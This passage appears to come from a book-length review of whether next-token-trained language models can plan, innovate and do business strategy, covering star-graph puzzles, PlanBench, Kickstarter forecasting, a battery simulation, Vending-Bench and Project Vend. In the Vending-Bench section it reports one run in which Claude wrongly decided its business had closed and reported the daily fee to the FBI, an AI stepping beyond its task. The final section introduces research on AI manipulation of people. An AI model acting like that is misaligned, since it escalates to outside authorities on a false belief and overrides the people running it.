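This shortcut lets the network eliminate 91 percent of the loss without checking where the path is supposed to end. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over 100 possible numbers has a loss of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each of the four points after the centre, for a total of 18.4 nats. Copying removes the loss on the last three points. Narrowing the first step to the centre's five neighbours reduces the loss on that step to ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

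To confirm that the networks were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step and let them continue. For example, if the goal was 15 and the first step was 82, a copying network would continue to 40, 9 and 71. On five-arm puzzles, the networks followed the arm they were given to its end at least 99.5 percent of the time.

The remaining 1.6 nats still reward learning the right first step, but they do little to help the network find it. To predict 4, the network must look up 23 from 15, then 66 from 23, then 4 from 66, all before it writes anything. If one of these lookups is wrong, the prediction is no better than a guess, so getting the other two right doesn't lower the loss. If each lookup had ten candidate operations, training would have to find one combination among 1,000 for this arm, or among ten billion for an arm that needed ten lookups.

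The later points on the path could have helped the network learn the first step, because they give the same chain in the opposite direction. But once the network can predict them by copying, it learns nothing more about the chain from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, which leaves nothing to copy, and it was right 18.9 percent of the time. The first step is therefore hard to learn by itself.

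### Repairs to the training

The simplest repair is to have the network write the path backwards, as 15, 23, 66, 4, 7. Each step is then a single lookup. Another is "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier steps with blanks, so that the network has to predict the whole path from the list of arrows. These are the results for five arms:

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
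|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Earlier steps replaced with blanks | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

Reversing the path works because it puts the necessary reasoning into the text. This makes the missing-process doubt more precise, since the networks could learn the puzzle from text that contained the working but not from text with only the finished answer. Teacherless training doesn't need the working, but it is much harder to learn from. The small transformer and Mamba mostly could not fit even the training puzzles this way, and GPT-2 Large failed with twenty arms or with very long ones. Where it succeeded, it learned to predict the end of the path before the beginning, which suggests that it had found the backward solution on its own.

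Later researchers have found other fixes. In multi-token prediction, a network predicts several future tokens at each position instead of one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined a two-layer transformer trained this way on a tiny star and found that it worked backwards from the end point. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token solved close to 100 percent of the puzzles for every star tested. The paper also found that several multi-token methods made ordinary next-token predictions significantly worse.

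*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a network feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps before choosing a token. The method did substantially better than ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku. All of these repairs change what the network learns from, so they support Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that the problem was the training method, not the transformer.

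It is much less certain whether this failure affects models trained on ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to have been a double agent. The writer had to decide that the friend was a double agent before writing the betrayal. A network that is given the betrayal first can predict much of the explanation from it, and may never learn that the betrayal was planned around the explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that such a network would write arbitrary twists and then invent forced explanations for them. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that they did not try very large models.

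### Is the puzzle about planning?

According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan offer the puzzle as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. Frydenlund disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). He found several minor changes that let small, standard transformers learn the puzzle by ordinary next-token prediction.

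One change let the training goal be any point on an arm, not just its end. If the goal is 66, the network needs only one lookup to find 4, and it can then progress to more distant goals. Mixing arms of different lengths helped in a similar way. Both changes leave the copying shortcut available, so Frydenlund concludes that copying is not the whole explanation. He thinks the original puzzles failed to teach the task because they included no easier versions to start from.

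Internet text contains easy and hard problems of many kinds, so it is more like Frydenlund's training puzzles than the original ones. His result makes it less likely that the failure carries over to large language models. But none of his repairs worked reliably as the stars grew, and his largest star had only five arms. Allowing any point to be the goal also worked much less well under conditions closer to the original experiment, where only 3 of 20 training runs succeeded.

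Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning. He had networks first write a list matching the first point of each arm with its last, a task that requires no choice between arms. The networks learned to solve the puzzle in only 4 of 80 runs, usually because they could not follow an arm from one end to the other. He infers that following an arm is the hard part and that choosing between arms is comparatively easy. His correction is useful, but working out where a chain of steps leads before taking the first one is a large part of what people mean by planning.

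Networks can sometimes learn the first step without any of the help that Frydenlund gave them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge star for all the training examples and did not list its arrows in the prompt. The network had to memorise each arrow separately, in both directions, and was also trained to find paths on most of the arms. The researchers then tested it on arms that it had never seen from end to end. On stars with up to 50,000 points, ordinary networks predicted the first step with up to 100 percent accuracy, even when training had scored them only on that step.

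The network managed this by placing the points of each arm close together in its internal representation, although it had seen only neighbouring pairs. It can then find the right first step by picking the neighbour of the centre that lies nearest the goal, which takes one comparison instead of up to ten lookups. This resembles the case of the hundred laboratories, in which a model learns a curve that no single paper contains. Nobody knows why networks organise their memory this way, as the paper's title states.

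The contrast also gives some support to Byrnes, who expects models to have much more trouble with an unfamiliar subject in the prompt than with one they learned in training. However, the puzzles were artificial and most of the networks were small, so the results don't show how well a large model can use a new textbook.

### Learning to produce something new

The star puzzle has one correct answer, but a researcher looking for an idea wants one that nobody has had before. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four small tasks to measure this kind of originality. They compare one task to writing a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

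In the task, called sibling discovery, each training example names two children and then their parent. The network has to produce new examples from the same hidden family tree. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, different from one another and absent from the training data.

The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then any two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, this requires learning 5,000 parent–child links. But in next-token training, the input already contains both children when the network predicts the parent, so it can infer the parent from them without learning to choose one in advance. It must then learn directly which child can follow which, and because there are 100 × 50 × 50, or 250,000, such pairs, it needs far more examples.

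Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a pretrained Google model with 2 billion weights. They trained one version further on next-token prediction alone and another on a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The version trained on the mixture scored nearly five times as high on sibling discovery and on a similar task, finding triangles in a network. The version trained only on next-token prediction lost points mostly because it repeated its training examples.

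They also tried a diffusion model, which starts with a blank sequence and fills in all the positions over several rounds. It scored up to five times as high as an ordinary transformer of about the same size. As on the star puzzle, teacherless training helped small transformers little or not at all.

Another experiment addresses the typicality doubt by showing that a program that always picks the most probable token can still produce something unusual if randomness is added early enough. A sampling program usually adds randomness each time it picks a token, but by then the network may already need a plan. The researchers instead put a meaningless random string in front of every training example and supplied new strings when they used the network. It then produced varied and original answers even without random sampling. For Gemma, ordinary random sampling without these strings produced almost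 no original answers. The researchers don't fully understand why meaningless strings work so well.

These tasks test a modest kind of originality, because every new answer comes from the same family tree or follows the same pattern as the training examples. Next-token prediction learned less from the same data, but it didn't fail completely as it had on the star puzzle. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. When they trained models to summarise news, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied and did not make the small models' summaries more varied.

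### When small mistakes add up

In the star puzzle, the network goes wrong at the first step. Given the correct first step, it can follow even a forty-point arm with hardly a mistake. The own-outputs doubt is about the opposite problem, in which a system is good at each step but its mistakes accumulate.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation learning in 2010. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a careful driver. The driver's records contain few examples of how to get back on the road, so once the program drifts off, it may keep making mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each step while still in familiar situations, and every step after its first error also goes wrong, the expected number of bad steps in a journey of T steps is at most

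ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 5 bad steps in a journey of 100 and about 20 in a journey of 200. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell's general bound on the extra loss is εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra loss.

LeCun's simpler argument about language models generalises the earlier example of a model that gets 99 steps in 100 right. If each token has a probability e of being an error that the model never repairs, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

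P = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, P is 13 percent after 200 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. But P is extremely sensitive to e, and for e = 0.0001 it is still 90 percent after 1,000 tokens. Correcting mistakes can make as much difference. If a model makes a mistake on one token in a hundred but corrects 95 percent of them, the effective e is 0.0005, and P after 1,000 tokens rises to 61 percent.

Theory published since then gives some reassurance. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a kind of imitation learning. They build on a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which assumes that one of the candidate models matches the true distribution of text exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, training on n texts then selects a model whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1,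 falls short of the original by at most

√(2 ln(M/δ)/n)

where M is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates, 40,000 texts and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.03. The length of the texts doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for a paragraph and a book.

This guarantee fails if no candidate matches the true distribution, and a network of limited size probably cannot match all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction may then produce a model whose output gets worse with length, even though a much better candidate was available. They also prove that no method that only adds up a penalty for each token can avoid this in every case.

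In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words from the list came in. The models only had to repeat the same simple step, which required no planning or knowledge. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes of their own.

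Larger models were just as vulnerable to this effect, but models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer largely avoided it. Sinha and colleagues also point out that LeCun's kind of arithmetic can give encouraging results. A system that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693.

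With checking, models can complete much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handled a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead in a vote. It completed the puzzle without an error. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the work into single moves, so the models only had to carry out a plan.

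In Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle, checking and backtracking can often make up for a failure to learn the right first step. A program can easily check whether a path ends at the goal, and a network that guesses among five arms will find the right one within ten attempts 89 percent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that these methods can repair accumulated errors but not this failure is therefore too strong for their own puzzle. The failure becomes serious when a task has many such choices. With ten steps and five options at each, there are nearly 10 million possible paths, too many to try at random.

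### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote poetry, it often chose the rhyme before writing the rest of the line. They had expected something like word-by-word writing, with the model looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The finding suggests that next-token training doesn't always make a model shortsighted, although this model had also had post-training.

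Researchers used a second network to break down the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. The first line of the poem was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

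To test whether these features influenced the line, the researchers changed them and let the model continue. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", though this no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line changed too, so the model had been using the planned word to select the words before it, much as someone solving the star puzzle works back from the goal.

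Next-token prediction can reward this kind of planning indirectly. A network that predicts the line will end in "rabbit" can give a higher probability to "starving", which comes a few words earlier. Even a rough guess at the rhyme improves the prediction a little, whereas in the star puzzle, getting two of the three lookups right doesn't improve it at all. This may be why the model learned to plan a rhyme while much simpler networks failed to learn a task that looks much simpler.

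The experiment refutes the claim that a system which writes one token at a time cannot plan ahead, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining. Some evidence comes from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, cite a study in which researchers could predict tokens two or three places ahead from the activity in the model's middle layers. They call this planning, but it is weaker evidence than the poem, because a model may represent "York" and "City" together after reading "New" without having chosen a later word and worked out how to reach it.

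### Stacking blocks in plain and disguised words

A plan for a line of verse covers only a few words, and almost any fluent line will do. PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, requires exact plans. In its best-known problems, the system reads a description of a few coloured blocks and must give a series of moves that will stack them in a certain way. A hand can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Software carries out the plan and checks the result, so a plan that sounds right but doesn't work scores nothing.

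The disguised version keeps the rules but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. A model that has learned the usual patterns of block-stacking from text should do much worse on the disguised one.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati compared earlier language models with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The best of the earlier models on the plain problems, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, solved 62.6 percent of them, and no earlier model solved even 5 percent of the disguised ones. o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones.

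The earlier models' sharp drop in scores on the disguised problems suggests that they depended heavily on familiar wording. Frydenlund similarly suspects that a network could reconstruct an arm of the star puzzle much more easily if the puzzle's meaningless numbers were given suitable meanings. People also find it harder to reason with misleading words, so a model that does worse on the disguised version may still grasp the rules, though a score below 5 percent gives little evidence that it does.

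o1-preview's improvement is too large to explain by familiarity with block-stacking, since it was greatest where the familiar words were missing. It still had clear limits. On plain problems with more blocks, which needed at least 20 moves, it solved only about 24 percent. It also recognised only about a quarter of the impossible problems it received, and often produced a plan for one anyway.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1-preview also wrote far more working for each answer than the earlier models did. Reinforcement learning and longer working may be closely connected, though. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a puzzle in which a model must work out whether a list contains an odd or even number of minus signs. Suppose a tenth of the training examples show the working and the rest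 give only the answer. A model that imitates both kinds is nearly always right when it shows its working, but only half the time when it doesn't. Keeping only its correct answers raises the share with working from 10 to 18 percent, and training on those answers makes the model show its working more often. Reinforcement learning can thus strengthen a useful behaviour that was rare in the original training text.

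More recent models have narrowed the gap further. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on problems from an international planning competition, which are harder than the original PlanBench set. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. The models had received extensive post-training, and they were given all the rules and available moves, which people planning outside a puzzle seldom have.

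## Business strategy: forecasts, simulated firms and running a shop

Managers deciding whether to enter a new market don't have a complete list of rules and permitted moves, as they would in a planning puzzle, and they may not find out for years whether they chose well. Some scholars of business strategy argue that AI trained on past data can't make such decisions. Others have begun to test models on parts of the job, such as forecasting which ventures will succeed, managing a simulated company and running a small shop.

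### The argument from flight

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI predicts from past data, while people reason from theories about causes. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900 the record consisted mostly of failed machines, so a forecaster relying on it would have predicted that the next one would fail. The inventors who succeeded had a theory of what makes flight possible and used it to choose their experiments. Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a mismatch between what someone believes and what the data support, and argue that theories let people intervene in the world and generate new data.

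Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School uses the same example, the Wright brothers, to argue the opposite. His reply appears in Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a set of short essays that grew out of a conference debate. He notes that the brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. In his view, most innovation and most strategy combine existing knowledge in new ways, and AI can search these combinations much faster than people can.

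The flight example also conflates predicting whether an attempt will succeed with deciding whether to make it. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and has a 5 percent chance of earning $100,000. A good forecaster will predict failure, but the attempt is still worth paying for because it returns $5,000 on average. An accurate forecast of failure was therefore no reason for the Wrights to stop. But somebody had to come up with a design that had even a 5 percent chance, and Felin and Holweg's argument is more convincing on that point.

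In his essay for the debate, Felin imagines a language model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the earth goes round the sun. He says the model would call this view delusional. Its answer would depend on the prompt, because the training text would include Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632. A good predictor given a page of the *Dialogue* would continue the argument that the earth moves, but neither answer would show that the model had weighed the evidence.

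Felin presents Ranke-4B, one of the models trained only on old text, as an empirical test of his thought experiment. He concludes that such models cannot reason about new problems, but he reports no experiment with Ranke-4B. We would also learn little from a failure by such a small model.

His better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists, who invest in young companies and make most of their money from a few huge successes. Those who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ventures that occasionally did extremely well. The study supports the typicality doubt, but it covers data-driven investment tools in general, so it doesn't show that a language model would have the same bias.

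Felin adds that AI learns what works on average, whereas a strategy has to suit a particular firm. He cites a finding by Gius that disagreement among the judges of start-ups is the best predictor of success. If that is right, averaging the judges' scores would throw away the most useful information. But disagreement is easy to measure, so a predictive system could use it.

### Common words and new ideas

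McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models tend to produce whatever people have written most often, relative to the prompt. He says this makes them excellent at summarising established knowledge but unable, for now, to make scientific and strategic breakthroughs. He attributes the limit to their architecture.

McBride argues that a model gives most of its probability to a small set of continuations because a few tokens are very common in the training text and most are rare. The sampling program then narrows the choice further. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set figure, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. He concludes that this filters out the rare formulations from which new ideas often come.

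However, a filter that removes improbable tokens would remove a new idea only if stating it required a very improbable token at some point. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which is high enough to survive any normal filter. The probability of the whole passage is 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the passage is almost certainly new. Ideas that were once shocking can also be stated entirely in ordinary words, such as "the earth goes round the sun".

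McBride's description fits base models best, since nothing in their training favours a true but unpopular idea over a false one. But the tendency to produce what people often write comes from the training objective, not the architecture, so the same kind of network will favour other outputs if its training rewards them.

McBride accepts that training on human ratings makes models less likely to repeat popular falsehoods. But this training rewards answers that people find helpful, polite and appropriate, which is different from rewarding strategies that work. Training on checked results moves a model further from the frequencies in the text. One of his examples of failure is a model that can't solve a familiar problem when the wording is unfamiliar. The older models failed this way on the disguised block-stacking problems, but o1-preview failed much less often.

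The computer scientist Jessica Hullman makes a more cautious version of the argument. She notes that reinforcement learning methods for language models generally keep a model fairly close to what it learned in pretraining, because moving too far makes it unstable. Companies may have enough past results to train a model for routine decisions, such as marketing campaigns. But she writes that it isn't clear what the correct answers in the training data would look like for a major decision that depends on innovation.

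### Strategy without a score

Felipe Csaszar, another contributor to Chatterji et al., also thinks the main obstacle is that strategy has no score comparable to the wins and losses a chess program learns from. He thinks researchers can overcome this, and wants them to build tests with measurable outcomes, such as how a share price reacts to an announcement. Language models would then be parts of larger systems that generate millions of options, simulate how competitors and customers would react, and keep the best options.

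He cites early evidence from a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. This shows that models can write plans investors like, but not that the plans would have made money.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did much better on a range of tasks than those who did not. But on one business case chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, though their write-ups received higher marks for quality. GPT-4 made their advice on this case more persuasive but less often correct, as the argument against text prediction would lead one to expect.

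Lakhani, who worked on the experiment, takes it as proof that the useful question is which tasks AI can do. He also objects to comparing AI with a perfect strategist, because executives rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information.

Mari Sako of Oxford thinks the hardest part of strategy comes before any of these tasks, when the strategist decides what the problem is. An exam leaves out that step because it supplies the problem. A model can search for ways to sell more batteries, for example, but someone has to ask whether the company should be selling batteries at all. The sociologist James Evans worries more about how people use a model's answers. In his group's experiments, people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when several AIs argued in front of them.

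The introduction to the journal issue containing these essays, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), divides strategy into four levels of causal reasoning, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation".

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if things continue as they are? | Hiring staff to meet forecast demand |
| 2. Intervention | What will happen if we do X? | Finding out whether putting floss next to toothpaste raises sales |
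| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did something we have never done? | Apple designing laptop chips after its success with phone chips |
| 4. New model | What would make a new goal possible? | Sam Walton working out the system behind Walmart |

Shoppers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, and a system that has learned this can predict sales at level 1. This pattern doesn't show that moving the floss would sell more of it, because the same people might buy both wherever the products are shelved. An experiment in a few shops would show whether moving it increases sales. At level 4, the business doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing comparable to observe.

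According to the introduction, AI is particularly strong at level 1, while framing problems and composing theories at level 4 remains distinctly human. The introduction also summarises a study relevant to level 3, in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models at matching business problems to useful analogies. The models rarely missed a good analogy but often proposed false ones, while people showed the opposite pattern. Such models can suggest analogies a strategist might miss, provided someone can recognise the false ones.

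Companies may hand decisions to AI before it has mastered the higher levels. According to the introduction, they will do so first where they can score performance, limit losses, state the goal clearly and hold someone responsible. An AI that sets prices well may get control of prices even if it has no theory of why customers buy. The essay leaves open whether AI will come to do strategy by learning to reason about causes or by getting good results some other way.

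### Ranking 30 live ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasting on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance to fund new products. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, models and people predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most. The projects had all launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. The researchers deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known, so no model could have remembered the answers.

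GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, covering the product, the team and the risks. The summaries left out the project's name, the money raised so far and backers' comments. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and wrote an analysis before each choice. Each project's number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking.

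The researchers also recruited 346 people with managerial experience, who each made three comparisons and together covered all 870. Three investors with MBA training ranked the whole set on paper and on camera, without AI or search engines. Everyone worked from the same summaries.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. These are some of the results, with the typical error (the root mean square of d) calculated from the formula:

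| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Gemini put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. (Other passages in the paper give the investor about 60 percent, but 67 fits the correlation better.)

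Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The managers' combined ranking also came from people who each saw only six projects. In a second sample of 26 projects, with no human participants, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, though GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well.

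For an investor, finding the few big successes matters more than ordering the failures. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the largest accounted for about 41 percent of the money raised by the top five. Csaszar and colleagues therefore calculated how much each forecaster's five top picks raised as a share of what the actual top five raised. Eleven models scored above 83 percent, and the managers scored 85 percent despite their poor overall ranking. The best investor scored only 50 percent. Because one project raised so much of the money, these scores depend heavily on a few choices. Still, many of the models found the big successes, which we would not expect from Felin's argument.

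The researchers think the results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models merely reproduce patterns in text. All the models had post-training, so the tournament can't show how much of this ability came from pretraining. But much of it could plausibly come from learning to predict text, because whether a project raises money depends on how people respond to a description of it, and the internet is full of product descriptions and responses to them.

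The tournament leaves out most of what a strategist does. Other people had invented the 30 products, and the models didn't have to build them, manage a team or respond to a competitor. A project that raises money on Kickstarter over a few weeks may still never make a profit. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the success of a new business model in an emerging industry may be much harder. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that some models can choose well among existing plans, but no evidence about whether they can form a good plan or carry one out.

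### Managing a battery company

Back Bay Battery is a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80 percent of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Sales of the old batteries begin to fall around the fourth year. Supercapacitor sales can grow very quickly, but only after several years of concentrated spending on research. A player who ignores supercapacitors can make a good profit while the company declines, and one who spends too much on them too early runs out of money.

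Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through the simulation, 21 of them commercial and 13 open-source. Each simulated year, a program gave the model the company's results and market news. The model returned 14 numbers, covering sales forecasts, prices and research spending, and explained its strategy. The simulation could fire the model for missing its sales forecasts badly or for making losses three years in a row. None of the models had special training for the task.

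Teaching notes for the simulation are online, so a model might remember how to win. The researchers therefore reworded the briefing and replaced the names, so that the company became "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". To check the disguise, they asked six models how to win the simulation. Four described it in detail when given its real name, but none gave useful advice when given "EnergyCo". This shows only that the new name didn't reveal the simulation. A model that read the full briefing, with its two technologies and eight yearly decisions, might still have recognised it.

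The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same dataset. For comparison with people, the researchers used the first attempts of 249 MBA students between 2018 and 2025. The students' average profit was $62.1 million on revenue of about $1.3 billion. They had been studying how new technologies displace old ones, which probably helped them, and they played outside class without supervision.

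GPT-3.5 and other early models did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But more powerful models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below that average. They made high profits from the old batteries and neglected the new technology. GPT-5, for example, recommended pausing all research on it because of the long wait and the poor fit with the current market.

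The project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes this as a recent regression by the latest models. Release dates can't be the whole explanation, because the versions of o3 and o4-mini in the test have the same date, 16 April 2025. The gap between those two looks more like a difference between larger and smaller models. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models perform.

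Part of the problem may be that the prompt included no goal beyond making the year's strategic decisions. Higher revenue raises two of the three measures in the score, so a model that tried only to maximise profit would do badly even if it succeeded. For example, a run that scores 1 for profit and 0.1 for each of the other measures gets 0.4 overall, while a run that scores 0.6 on all three gets 0.6.

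To test this, Allen and McDonald added an instruction to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the smaller models had done with the original prompt. o3-mini did much worse with the same instruction, because it spent too much on the new technology and was fired early. Removing the possibility of being fired did not change the overall pattern.

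The danger of clinging to an old technology is one of the best-known lessons in business writing, and the simulation exists to teach it. A system that repeated the most common advice should therefore have done quite well, so the bias towards the familiar that Felin and McBride describe does not easily explain the neglect of new technology. The successful models may have repeated that advice, and Allen and McDonald say they want to measure the ability to apply general ideas of this kind.

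The simulation tests more of strategy than the Kickstarter tournament does, because the models had to commit money over several years and deal with the consequences. Some could combine familiar options into a workable plan and adjust it. But the simulation defined the products, customers and possible decisions in advance. A program also collected the information and entered the decisions, so the models had to do little more than fill in a form correctly each year to carry out their plans.

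### Keeping a small business going

A shopkeeper needs less foresight than the head of a battery company but has to do many small things reliably. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in early 2025, simulates a vending machine business. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Each step is easy, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens.

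Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model broke down in some runs. Often a model wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, and made further mistakes as a result. In one run Claude decided that its business had closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. We would expect such breakdowns if the own-outputs doubt is right. They did not cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. In a later version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, the best models of late 2025 turned $500 into about $5,000.

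In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and employees persuaded it to give discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A competent shopkeeper would have ordered the drink for the profit, and Claude could certainly have explained that reasoning.

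A second phase later that year used newer models and better tools, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the model follow set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Shops have procedures like these because people forget things and make impulsive promises too. But people, not the model, noticed what was going wrong and wrote the procedures, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to run a business from its own mistakes.

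## Persuading and manipulating people

In Anthropic's shop, customers talked Claude into giving discounts. Many researchers worry more about the reverse, language models that talk people into things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A charity that tells people how many children a donation will feed is persuading them, but it would be manipulating them if it falsely claimed that the appeal closes tonight.

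Most experiments measure only persuasion. They compare people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model, and a ten-point shift looks the same whether someone weighed good evidence or believed an invented statistic. To detect manipulation, researchers also have to examine how the model changed people's opinions.

The argument that text prediction doesn't teach such abilities may be weakest for persuasion. A persuasive message can work as soon as somebody reads it, whereas somebody has to carry out a laboratory protocol before it achieves anything. The training text is also full of attempts to persuade, such as adverts, sermons, campaign speeches and quarrels between strangers.

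However, this text seldom records whether the reader was persuaded. An advert doesn't come with its sales figures, so the doubt about missing outcomes applies here too. People in online discussions sometimes say they have changed their minds, but most readers don't say whether they were persuaded. Cicero was trained on millions of players' messages and was still less persuasive than people.

### What more pretraining adds

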